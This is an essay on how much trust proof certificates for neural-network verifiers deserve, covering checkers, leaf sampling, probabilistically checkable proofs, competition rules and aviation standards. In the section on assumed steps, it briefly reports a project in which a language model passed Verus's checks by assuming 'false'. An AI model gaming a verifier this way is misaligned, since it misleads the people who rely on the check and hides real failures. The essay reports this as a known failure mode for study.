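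Readers of an informal proof are only partly independent. They learned from similar textbooks and may find the same bad step convincing, which is presumably one reason Kempe's mistake lasted eleven years. Still, they bring different knowledge to the proof, and some test the theorem by using it in their own work. An unchecked certificate has had no such readers. PICID tests its own multipliers, but that test isn't independent, because it is part of the program whose work is in question.

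A certificate in a standard format could eventually receive more independent checks than most informal proofs do, but the possibility of these checks is no reason to trust it until someone runs one.

#### What the check would cost

A user can estimate how much computation checking a certificate will take from the size of the file, and knows that the checker will eventually finish if it has enough memory. Turning an informal proof into a derivation is much less predictable. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took a large team more than ten years.

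AI may reduce this advantage. Kallel and El Louadi note that the OpenAI release of August 2026 reports computing costs of less than $2,000 per problem. If AI systems can routinely formalise mathematical proofs for that price, people will also be able to afford to check informal proofs, though somebody will still have to read the formal statement.

Because certificates are quick to check, a missing check can also be a reason for doubt. The lack of a formal check is no reason to doubt an ordinary mathematics paper, because few authors attempt one. But if a supplier could have checked a certificate in a minute and reports no result, the customer should ask why, since the supplier may be hiding a failure. If the checker ran out of memory, the missing result is less suspicious, but the customer is still relying on the verifier alone for the verdict.

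The comparison also changes if nobody but the author has read the informal proof carefully, which may be true of Pelc's obscure theorem from 1970. An unchecked certificate from a verifier that has given thousands of correct answers is probably better evidence than such a proof, even though nobody understands why the network has the property. The certificate is also much easier to check, because the customer can run the checker the same day, while a specialist might need weeks to work through the old paper.

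## How much does an incomplete check establish?

An incomplete check of a certificate often establishes very little about the property the user cares about. A proof by cases needs every leaf, so a checker that has approved 9,999 of 10,000 leaves has shown only that any violation must lie in the remaining one. How much this helps depends on why the check is incomplete and how likely the missing part is to be wrong.

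### Ways to leave a check unfinished

The checker may run out of time before it reaches every leaf, but its result still holds for the leaves it has approved. On the altered toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), a checker that approves only the leaf with x ≥ 0 has correctly shown that y stays below 1.5 for those inputs. A user could keep this narrower guarantee and treat negative inputs as unverified. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) uses the term "gradual verifier" for a program that reports what percentage of statements it has shown to be safe. Such a percentage can mislead, because one remaining leaf might contain most of the inputs that the network receives in practice.

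A proof can also contain steps that its author has only assumed. Isabelle and Lean accept "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Verus has similar commands, such as "assume" and "admit". An added axiom can cause the same problem. If someone adds the assumption x ≥ 0 to the altered toy network, a checker will correctly accept a proof that y stays below 1.5, although the claim is false without the assumption. A contradictory assumption is even worse, because any claim follows from it. Philipp cites one project in which a language model learned to pass Verus's checks by assuming "false", and another in which filters rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe.

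Assumed steps do much less harm if the user can see them. Philipp's system keeps a list of every placeholder, axiom and trusted component, and a tool compares the list with the code. In tests, the tool at first overlooked an assumption of "false" in a separate file that the program included. The system treats gaps in its certificates for the solver z3 more strictly. Like PICID, z3 marks steps it can't justify as holes. These always fail their check, but the checker ignores any that the final contradiction doesn't use. If the contradiction depends on an assumption that isn't in the user's problem, the checker reports a weaker result that never counts as certified.

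Some checkers skip steps. According to Philipp, one of them is Carcara, which accepted most of PICID's certificates. Those certificates may not contain any of the steps Carcara skips, but a user needs to know which steps a checker skips before relying on its approval.

Finally, nobody may have run the checker at all, which leaves the user with only the verifier's record.

### Checking a sample of the leaves

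If checking every leaf would take too long, it's tempting to check a random sample. Suppose a certificate has 10,000 leaves, one of them bad, and the checker examines 100. The chance that the bad leaf is in the sample is 100/10,000, or 1%. More generally, if a fraction q of the leaves is bad, the chance that n random checks find at least one is about

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the leaves are bad, 299 checks find one with 95% probability, even in an enormous certificate. For a certificate with 10,000 leaves, the figures are roughly these:

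| Bad leaves | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 64% | 300 |

A factory can inspect screws this way because a few faulty ones in a large batch are acceptable, but a proof fails if even one leaf is bad, so the first row is the one that matters. Real failures can be nearly as rare. In the 2022 tests of Marabou, the rejected certificates had about five rejected leaves each, and an average certificate had about 13,000 leaves. A random sample of 299 leaves would catch at least one of five bad ones in a certificate that size only about 11% of the time.

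A clean sample is strong evidence against wholesale failure. If the file were full of random multipliers, the first few checks would almost certainly reveal it. But if 299 sampled leaves from a file of 13,000 all pass, about 130 others could still be bad. Sampling also can't find a leaf that the certificate omits, so the checker has to confirm separately that the splits cover every case. Sampling often saves very little time. Marabou's ACAS Xu certificates take an average of 0.2 milliseconds to check per list of multipliers, and at that rate checking 10,000 leaves takes about two seconds.

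### Making one error show up everywhere

Random checks would work much better if a single error affected most of the proof. Rewriting a proof as a probabilistically checkable proof makes this happen. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues proved that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of such a proof, however long it is. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with probability at least one half. Ten independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to below one in 1,000.

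The main trick uses polynomials. A polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere equals zero at no more than d points. This remains true if we replace every number by its remainder after division by some large prime, which keeps the set of points finite. In a simplified version, number the leaves from 1 to 10,000 and build a polynomial e(x) from the certificate so that e(i) is 0 if leaf i passes its check and something else if it fails. Let Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 10,000), which is 0 at every leaf number. If all the leaves pass, e(x) is divisible by Z(x), so there is a polynomial q(x) with

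e(x) = Z(x)·q(x)

The prover writes out the values of e and q, and the checker tests this equation at a random x. If leaf i is bad, the left side isn't 0 at x = i, but the right side is, whatever q the prover chose. The two sides are therefore different polynomials. If their degrees are at most 30,000, they agree at no more than 30,000 points, so a checker that picks from a million points misses the bad leaf at most 3% of the time. Checking one random leaf of the original certificate would miss it 99.99% of the time. (A real system also has to confirm that the written values come from polynomials of limited degree and that e matches the certificate.)

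The prover has to process the whole certificate to create the new proof, so a customer who already has an ordinary certificate may as well check it directly. The method is more useful if the customer has far less computing power than the prover. Succinct cryptographic proofs make this method practical. The prover publishes a short fingerprint of the long proof, which prevents later changes to its contents, and then reveals only the entries that the random test checks. Such a proof is convincing only if the prover can't break the cryptography.

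*Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that combines CROWN's linear bounds with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In PANDA, the hidden data are the network's weights, so a company could let a regulator check a robustness guarantee without handing over its model. The regulator would still need evidence that the hidden network is the one in the product.

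CROWN on its own doesn't split cases, so PANDA doesn't show how to compress a certificate with thousands of leaves. As Philipp mentions, zero-knowledge proofs can already show that a logical formula has no solution, so a version for case splits seems feasible, but nobody seems to have built one for networks yet.

### What a passed check adds

Suppose 0.5% of a verifier's "holds" verdicts are wrong, and a checker would reject 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 verdicts, 500 are wrong, and the checker accepts 50 of them. If it also accepts all 99,500 correct verdicts, the chance that an accepted verdict is wrong is 50/99,550, or about 0.05%.

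False alarms hardly change the chance that an accepted verdict is wrong. It stays at about 0.06% even if the checker rejects 14% of correct verdicts, as Marabou's did in 2022. A rejection raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 0.5% to about 3%. The user should investigate the rejection, but the property probably holds.

The 90% detection rate matters much more, and any fault that the checker shares with the verifier lowers it. Suppose half of the 500 wrong verdicts come from a program that translates the network into equations for both the verifier and the checker. The checker then lets through all 250 of those and 25 of the others, so a verdict that passes still has about a 0.28% chance of being wrong. Even if the checker caught every other mistake, the chance would be 0.25%. If all the wrong verdicts came from the shared program, passing the check would give the user no reason to be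 more confident.

By the same calculation, a spot check adds little. A sample of 100 leaves has a 1% chance of catching a single bad leaf among 10,000, so passing the check lowers a 0.5% chance of error only to 0.495%.

### The chance that the checker is perfect

A figure like 90% would be hard to obtain, because real false certificates are rare and a checker may handle invented ones differently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies a similar problem in safety systems with two components, or channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is conventional software that presumably has faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect.

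A program is "perfect" in this context if it will never fail in operation, however long people use it. In *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby suggests that even someone who doubts that a program is perfect might admit that it could be. We can then speak of the program's probability of perfection, which rises as engineers test and verify it more.

Normally you can't multiply the failure rates of two channels, because the same difficult situation may defeat both. But B is either perfect or not before any particular situation arises. This makes it possible to multiply a different pair of numbers, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*:

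P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

For a certificate, the verifier can be A and the checker B, since a cautious user relies on a verdict only if both approve. If the verifier is wrong 0.5% of the time and there is a 10% chance that the checker has any soundness bug, the bound is 0.05%. This is the same figure as before, but it doesn't require an estimate of how often a faulty checker misses errors, because the bound makes the cautious assumption that it misses all of them. The approach suits Marabou's checker in Imandra much better than a checker that relies on Gurobi, because the Imandra checker's soundness proof is a good reason to think it may be perfect.

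Zhao and colleagues also point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers won't be independent. Suppose one team wrote both programs, and you think it is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful team's verifier would be wrong 0.1% of the time, and its checker would have a 2% chance of being imperfect. For a careless team, the figures would be 0.9% and 18%. The averages are still 0.5% and 10%, but you need to multiply each team's figures before averaging, which gives a bound of about 0.08% instead of 0.05%.

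Using a checker without failure can raise the probability that it is perfect. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses Bayes' theorem to model how this probability changes as software runs without failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a checker is perfect, and that otherwise it accepts one false certificate in 100. If it correctly rejects 300 false certificates in a row, the chance that it is perfect rises to about 95%. But if an imperfect version would accept only one in a million, the same record leaves the chance at about 50%. Tests like these can't distinguish a perfect checker from a nearly perfect one, though the difference would matter little to most users.

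### Probabilities inside the claim

A probability like 0.5% measures our doubt about a "holds" verdict. Some other guarantees include a probability in the claim itself, which is easy to confuse with doubt about whether the claim is true.

Randomized smoothing involves both kinds. The method adds random noise to an image many times and answers with the label that the network gives most often. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the network gives this label to at least a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, the answer can't change within a distance of

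R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

In this example, p is part of the claim, so the network can mislabel 1% of the noisy copies without breaking the guarantee. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. A program estimates it from, say, 100,000 noisy copies and uses a lower bound that has a 99.9% chance of being correct. The other 0.1% is the chance that unlucky noise makes the guarantee wrong, so out of 1,000 images guaranteed this way, up to one guarantee will be wrong on average.

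If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), from the same formula as the chance of finding a bad leaf. Sampling works much better here because the claim allows some exceptions.

Conformal methods also give a guarantee that allows exceptions. We can draw 999 random inputs from the covered region and record the correct label's lead on each. If a new input is drawn the same way, its lead is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that its lead is smaller than all the others is therefore at most one in 1,000, averaged over all the samples we might have drawn.

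A conformal guarantee that allows one exception in 1,000 randomly chosen inputs doesn't establish how the network behaves on the worst input in the region, which an attacker may search for deliberately. Proving the conformal theorem in Lean would make us more certain of the theorem, but the guarantee would still allow one exception in 1,000.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, describes a similar confusion about prime numbers. Mathematicians sometimes call a number "a probable prime" because it has passed a random test. "Probable" describes the evidence, since the number itself is either prime or not. Likewise, a 0.5% chance that a verdict is wrong doesn't mean that the network is robust on 99.5% of inputs.

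### Should a proof depend on chance?

Michael Rabin devised this random test. If a number n isn't prime, more than three quarters of the numbers below it are "witnesses", and a quick calculation with any one of them proves that n isn't prime. If n is prime, it has no witnesses. The test picks k smaller numbers at random and declares n prime if none is a witness. If n isn't prime, the chance that the test wrongly declares it prime is below 1/4^k, or less than one in a trillion for k = 20. The test works so well because evidence against a false claim is widespread, as it is in a probabilistically checkable proof but not in a certificate with one bad leaf.

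Mathematicians still don't accept Rabin's random test as a proof that n is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for a reason connected with finding truth or avoiding error, and found none satisfactory. Dividing n by every number up to √n counts as a proof, but it takes far more calculations than Rabin's test, and each one could go wrong, so the random test can be more reliable overall. Trial division also gives little idea of why n is prime, so greater understanding doesn't explain why mathematicians accept it. Perhaps they don't want to be wrong through bad luck, but Fallis sees no reason to fear bad luck more than a slip in a calculation. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list, he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results with this kind of probabilistic support.

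Easwaran replies that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that an expert should be able to become convinced just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. A list of 100 numbers that aren't witnesses doesn't meet this standard. Even if n isn't prime, up to a quarter of the numbers below it may not be witnesses, so a dishonest author can often find 100 of them. Readers have to take the author's word that the choice was random. Using a fixed list, such as one from the digits of π, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an author who is free to choose n can look for a composite n with no witnesses on the list. Readers can run the test with their own random numbers, but this gives them new evidence and doesn't transfer the author's proof.

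Easwaran thinks that transferability mainly benefits the mathematical community, whose members can check one another's work without giving anyone special authority. He leaves open whether mathematicians should keep insisting on it. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis (2013) agrees that the community's goals matter but denies that transferability explains a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs.

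Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a different reason to reject probabilistic proofs. If Rabin's test lets you know that n is prime, you can deduce that any particular untested number isn't a witness to n being composite. But your evidence about that number is purely statistical, like your evidence that a lottery ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that you can know a ticket will lose before the draw. Hamami may be right about what counts as knowledge, but someone deciding whether to install a network should still prefer a one in a trillion chance of error to a 0.5% chance.

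By Fallis's standard, an unchecked certificate is no more trustworthy for being a deductive proof. If its verifier is wrong 0.5% of the time, the certificate is much weaker evidence than 20 rounds of Rabin's test would be for a prime number. Certificates do better on Easwaran's account, because the file contains all the steps and it doesn't matter who wrote them. But a reader has to go through the steps to be convinced. For a real certificate this takes a computer, and Easwaran considers computer proofs a borderline case. Until someone runs the checker, the customer has to trust the verifier, which a transferable proof is supposed to make unnecessary.

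A supplier's report that 100 random leaves passed barely reduces the chance of error, and the customer can't tell whether the supplier picked leaves that were sure to pass. Customers can prevent this by choosing the leaves themselves after they receive the file.

Many succinct cryptographic proofs automate this choice. A public function calculates the test points from the proof's fingerprint, so any reader can confirm that the prover didn't pick them. Easwaran's objection to fixed lists still partly applies, because a dishonest prover can keep altering the proof until the test points are favourable. With a 3% chance of success per attempt, as in the polynomial example, this would take about 33 attempts on average. Designers therefore make the chance far smaller, often around one in 2^100, so that no realistic amount of computing would be enough to find a proof that cheats the test.

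## How much checking is enough?

The amount of checking needed depends on how much harm a wrong "holds" verdict could do. For comparing research tools, the verdict alone may be enough. For an aircraft, it's reasonable to demand a certificate that a verified checker has accepted, a bound on rounding in the deployed network, and a review of the specification. No current tool for general ReLU networks seems to supply all three. Other fields that rely on automated proofs have had longer to decide what they will accept, and some are much stricter.

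### What competitions demand

A SAT solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" is a claim that no choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. It corresponds to an answer of "holds" from a network verifier.

According to *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, the first known attempt to have an independent program verify solvers' proofs was a special track of the 2005 SAT competition. Only one solver had any success, and its proofs were extremely long because of how it built them. A revised procedure shortened them by several orders of magnitude. The 2013 SAT Competition required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. By 2016 the rule also covered the main track, and most leading solvers could write proofs.

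An undemanding format helped. In 2014 the organisers settled on a single format called DRAT, as SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) explains. A DRAT proof is mainly a list of the facts that the solver learned, in order, without reasons. To check the fact "x₁ or x₂", the checker assumes that both are false and follows the consequences. Suppose the formula requires all of these:

- x₁ or x₂ or not x₃
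- x₂ or x₃ or not x₄
- x₁ or x₃ or x₄

With x₁ and x₂ false, the first line forces x₃ to be false, the second then forces x₄ to be false, and the third can't be true. So "x₁ or x₂" follows from the formula. The SAT Competition once also supported proofs that spell out every step, but its *Certified UNSAT* reports that participants found they were too complicated to produce and took too much space to store. Duong and colleagues made a similar choice for neural networks by having verifiers record only the splits.

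SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify a solver if the checker its own team selected finds one of its proofs incorrect. SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists the checking programs available in 2026, including formally verified ones.

Storage is still a problem. Some proofs exceeded 100 GB in 2014, and *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest are now approaching a terabyte. Making proofs compulsory also didn't settle what counts as a valid one. *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken* (Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo, 2020) found that a large fraction of the proofs from the latest competition at the time broke the DRAT standard. The main issue was instructions to delete certain facts, which popular checkers ignored. The checkers were therefore enforcing a different rule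 from the written one, though this doesn't mean the solvers' answers were wrong.

The software verification competition, SV-COMP, also requires evidence. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* by Beyer and Strejček, a verifier that reports that a program is correct normally has to supply a "witness", which typically lists facts that hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. Another program, a validator, uses these facts to help prove the result again. The verifier earns 2 points if at least one validator confirms the witness, and it loses 32 if the program is incorrect.

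In SV-COMP, guessing that a program is correct would gain points on average only if the chance of being wrong were below 1/17, even if a validator confirmed the witness for every right guess. The threshold in VNN-COMP was 1/16, so the two competitions penalize errors almost equally. SV-COMP is stricter mainly because its organizers know the expected answers and give no points for a guess without a confirmed witness.

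But SV-COMP makes exceptions where witness formats or validators aren't ready. Verifiers don't need a witness to call a program correct in the categories for arrays, floating-point numbers and several kinds of memory error. The floating-point category is probably the most relevant to neural networks. The organisers are extending the requirement gradually. They say that validating a newer format for multi-threaded programs and termination was optional in 2026 and becomes mandatory in 2027.

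In 2026 the organisers also cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, a third of the verifier's limit, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. On average, Marabou's minimized ACAS Xu certificates would easily meet a one-third rule, but PICID's would not.

The Confluence Competition ranks tools both with and without requiring certificates. It concerns rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. A system is confluent if applying its rules in different orders can always lead back to a common result. In the competition's *CoCo 2026 Results* (2026), the tool CSI came first in five of the ordinary categories and FORT-h in two, but FORT-h beat CSI in a separate "reliability" ranking that counted only certified proofs. The tools entered different categories, so this doesn't prove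 that FORT-h makes fewer mistakes. The separate ranking does give developers a reason to produce certificates, without excluding anyone who can't.

VNN-COMP does not yet seem to require proofs for "holds" verdicts. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues called such a requirement "a longer term goal". *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of the last few competitions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the competition's goal as comparing scalability and speed, and its abstract mentions standard network and specification files but no certificates. Similarly, SMT-COMP, the competition for solvers like z3 and cvc5, listed five tracks for 2026, none of them for proofs.

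| Competition | Evidence needed for a "holds" | If the evidence is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, main track | A proof | Disqualification for an incorrect proof |
| SV-COMP | A witness that a validator confirms, in supported categories | No points |
| Confluence, reliability ranking | A certified proof | The answer doesn't count in this ranking |
| VNN-COMP | None | Not applicable; 150 points lost if a rival finds a counterexample |

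### What aviation demands

Developers of airliner software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, which sets stricter objectives where a failure would do more harm. They may use a tool in place of a required review or test, but if nobody verifies the tool's output, they have to "qualify" the tool by following a companion document, DO-330. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so for the most critical software it has to meet requirements similar to those for the software itself. A verifier can only miss an error, so it usually needs the lowest of five qualification levels, or the next one up if its results also justify dropping other checks on critical software.

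At the lowest level of qualification, the developer states what the tool must do in its intended use and shows, mainly by testing, that it does so. Nobody has to examine the tool's internal design. The verifier that ignored eight of nine wrong digits might well pass, because its bug appeared only in particular circumstances. For a network verifier, passing at this level is therefore weaker evidence than a good checker's approval of each certificate.

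The rules require a tool to be qualified only if nobody verifies its output, though, so a developer who checks every certificate could argue that only the checker needs to be qualified. That could mean examining a much shorter program, plus any solver it relies on.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets proofs replace some tests and reviews. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify that the method is sound and justify every assumption, including those about the computer that will run the software. All of these requirements are hard to meet for neural networks. The ONNX network format has no formal semantics, verifiers have wrongly reported that properties hold, and most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Even when the requirements are met, some tests on the real hardware are still compulsory.

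These documents also weren't written for learned components. DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements, but no requirement determines what a particular weight in a network should be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that would fill this gap. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of the subject, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*.

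The study's example was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins also contributed networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, and Kaulen and colleagues list the properties to be verified. Some require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when an input shifts, or to stay within an expected range for given sensor readings. An engineer can judge such properties more easily than a limit on pixel changes. The study concluded that formal methods could supply part of the evidence for learning assurance, especially about stability, but would have to work alongside testing because they don't scale to every network.

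EASA updated its guidance in 2024 to cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been working on a joint process standard for learned components. Until such rules are settled, an applicant has to agree with the regulator on what evidence a particular network needs.

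Outside aviation, the closest equivalent is ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. It covers the network's stability, its sensitivity to each input, the relevance of inputs to a decision, and the states that a system controlled by the network can reach. It also explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which should at least make people state the property and region clearly. But an organisation could follow the standard using a verifier that produces no certificates, so a customer can't tell from a reference to the standard whether anyone has checked a proof.

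### A ladder of checking

These policies suggest a ladder, from a bare verdict to a checked proof about the network that actually runs:

| What the user has | Errors it excludes | Errors that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict | None for certain, though a good record makes errors less likely | Bugs and rounding in the verifier, rounding in the deployed network, a wrong specification | One run |
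| The same verdict from independent verifiers | Most bugs that only one tool has | Shared solvers, shared designs, a wrong specification, rounding that all the tools ignore | One run per tool, and time to investigate disagreements |
| A certificate that an unverified checker has accepted | Most missing or faulty leaves | Bugs and rounding in the checker, mistakes in translating the network, a wrong specification, rounding in the deployed network | Writing the proof, then checking it for anything from under a second to longer than verification took |
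| A certificate that a verified checker has accepted in exact arithmetic | Faulty proofs of the translated problem, if the trusted base is sound | Mistakes in translation, a wrong specification, rounding in the deployed network | A soundness proof for the checker, done once, and much slower checks |
| The same, with the deployed arithmetic covered and the specification reviewed | Violations caused by rounding on the stated type of system, and the specification errors that reviewers notice | Errors that reviewers miss, faults in the trusted base or hardware, inputs outside the specification | Specialists' time, and fewer properties that pass |

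Comparing the results of two verifiers can catch an error that a checked certificate misses. If one verifier misreads the network file, its certificate may be a valid proof about the wrong equations. A second verifier with its own file reader may then give a different result. So a second run is still worth doing after a checker has accepted a certificate, and it normally takes little extra effort.

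A certificate can be checked in exact arithmetic even if the verifier that produced it was inexact. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that a verifier search with ordinary, untrusted solvers, then export its multipliers as fractions for a small checker to test exactly. These multipliers may be slightly off. If the right one is 1/3 and the solver writes 0.333333, a term 3x becomes 0.999999x and doesn't quite cancel −x. But if x lies between −1 and 1, the leftover changes the total by at most a millionth, so a refutation with a total of −0.5 still works as long as the checker includes the leftover in its calculation. Only leaves with totals very close to zero need better multipliers.

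Gokavarapu proves that the time for such a check grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The double-precision value of 0.1 is exactly 3602879701896397/36028797018963968, and sums of products of such numbers can be longer still. This helps explain why the Imandra checker was so much slower than the C++ one.

No general ReLU verifier seems to have reached the last row. Murray's check that allows for rounding comes closest, but it covers only robustness, and the program that runs it has no correctness proof.

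Users don't have to follow the table's order, but reading the specification should come first, because it needs no new software and a mistake in the specification makes every later check worthless.

How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on what a wrong verdict would cost. Suppose a checker would reduce the chance of a wrong "holds" from 0.5% to 0.05%. If a wrong verdict would cost $1 million, the check is worth $4,500, far more than the price of a few minutes of computing. If the verdict is one of 1,000 in a research table, the check may be worth almost nothing. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the specification is wrong, and that this error would also cost $1 million. A better checker that reduced the chance of a wrong "holds" from 0.05% to 0.005% would be worth only another $450, while a review that halved the risk from the specification would be worth $25,000.

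### What a claim should disclose

Someone who receives a "holds" can't tell how much checking lies behind it unless the supplier says so. A useful claim would disclose the following:

- The exact network file, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Otherwise the proof may be about an older version.
- The specification file, together with a description in feet, brightness or whatever units the user thinks in.
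- The arithmetic, meaning the number format, software and hardware that will run the network, and whether the proof allows for their rounding.
- The version and settings of the verifier and of any outside solver it called. A reader needs this to judge whether two verifiers are really independent.
- The certificate itself, or a statement that there isn't one.
- The checker, its version and its result, including any holes or skipped steps.
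- The remaining assumptions, such as a correct translation of the network into equations.

For a digit classifier, the claim could be short. It might state that the network with a given hash, computed in exact arithmetic, labels every image within 0.05 per pixel of a given test image as a 7. It would add that Marabou produced the attached certificate with default settings and that a named checker accepted every step. It would also state that nobody has bounded the rounding on the customer's phone or verified the translation into equations, so that the customer could see what is still missing.

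Competition organisers already ask for much of this. SV-COMP teams have to deposit their tools in a public archive, under a licence that lets anyone reproduce the results, and their papers should list the libraries and external tools they use. VNN-COMP's 2026 contribution papers should discuss assumptions and limitations, but the competition only recommends a permanent archive of the tool. Commercial suppliers that don't want to publish a network's weights can still publish a hash of the weights file and let an independent assessor run the checker on the file under a confidentiality agreement.

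### Would strict demands exclude the best tools?

The main objection to demanding certificates is that this would exclude the fastest verifiers and the largest networks, which is largely true. α,β-CROWN had the best results in VNN-COMP 2025 without producing certificates. The largest network in that competition, an image classifier in the secondary track, had 138 million parameters, while the certificate experiments with Marabou and PICID used networks of at most 1,750 ReLUs. If the competition had required proofs, most teams would probably have scored nothing for their "holds" verdicts. We would have learned much less about which search methods work, and developers might have neglected very useful methods that are hard to certify.

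A "holds" verdict that nobody can check is still evidence, even if it is of least use where the stakes are highest. An engineer who has a clean result from α,β-CROWN on a large pedestrian detector, along with good tests, knows more than one who has only the tests. But the result shouldn't be the reason for dropping another safeguard. Aviation's qualification rules are meant to control that use of tools.

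The objection is also weaker for some of the most critical networks, because they are small. The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks have only five inputs each, and nearly all of PICID's proofs about them passed a full check. The Collins networks have at most 262,000 parameters, so certificates for them may be a realistic next step. A strict demand would currently prevent developers of large vision systems from relying on formal proof at all. That may be right if the alternative is to treat an unchecked verdict as a proof.

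Some industrial users already require proofs from SAT solvers. Biere (2022) gives the example of railway interlocking, which prevents trains from receiving conflicting routes. He also notes that proofs stop competitors from taking unsound shortcuts. In VNN-COMP, a proof requirement would have removed all the "holds" verdicts that SobolBox reached by sampling.

A competition can encourage certificates without requiring them from everyone at once. The SAT competition tried a special track for certificates eight years before it first required them, and SV-COMP still exempts categories whose witness formats aren't ready. VNN-COMP could start by keeping its main ranking unchanged and adding one that counts only "holds" verdicts with accepted certificates, on benchmarks small enough for current proof-producing tools. It would also need to set a time limit for the checker and decide who chooses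 the checker. The new ranking would measure how much each tool slows down when it produces proofs, which is hard to judge now because most comparisons come from the tools' own developers.
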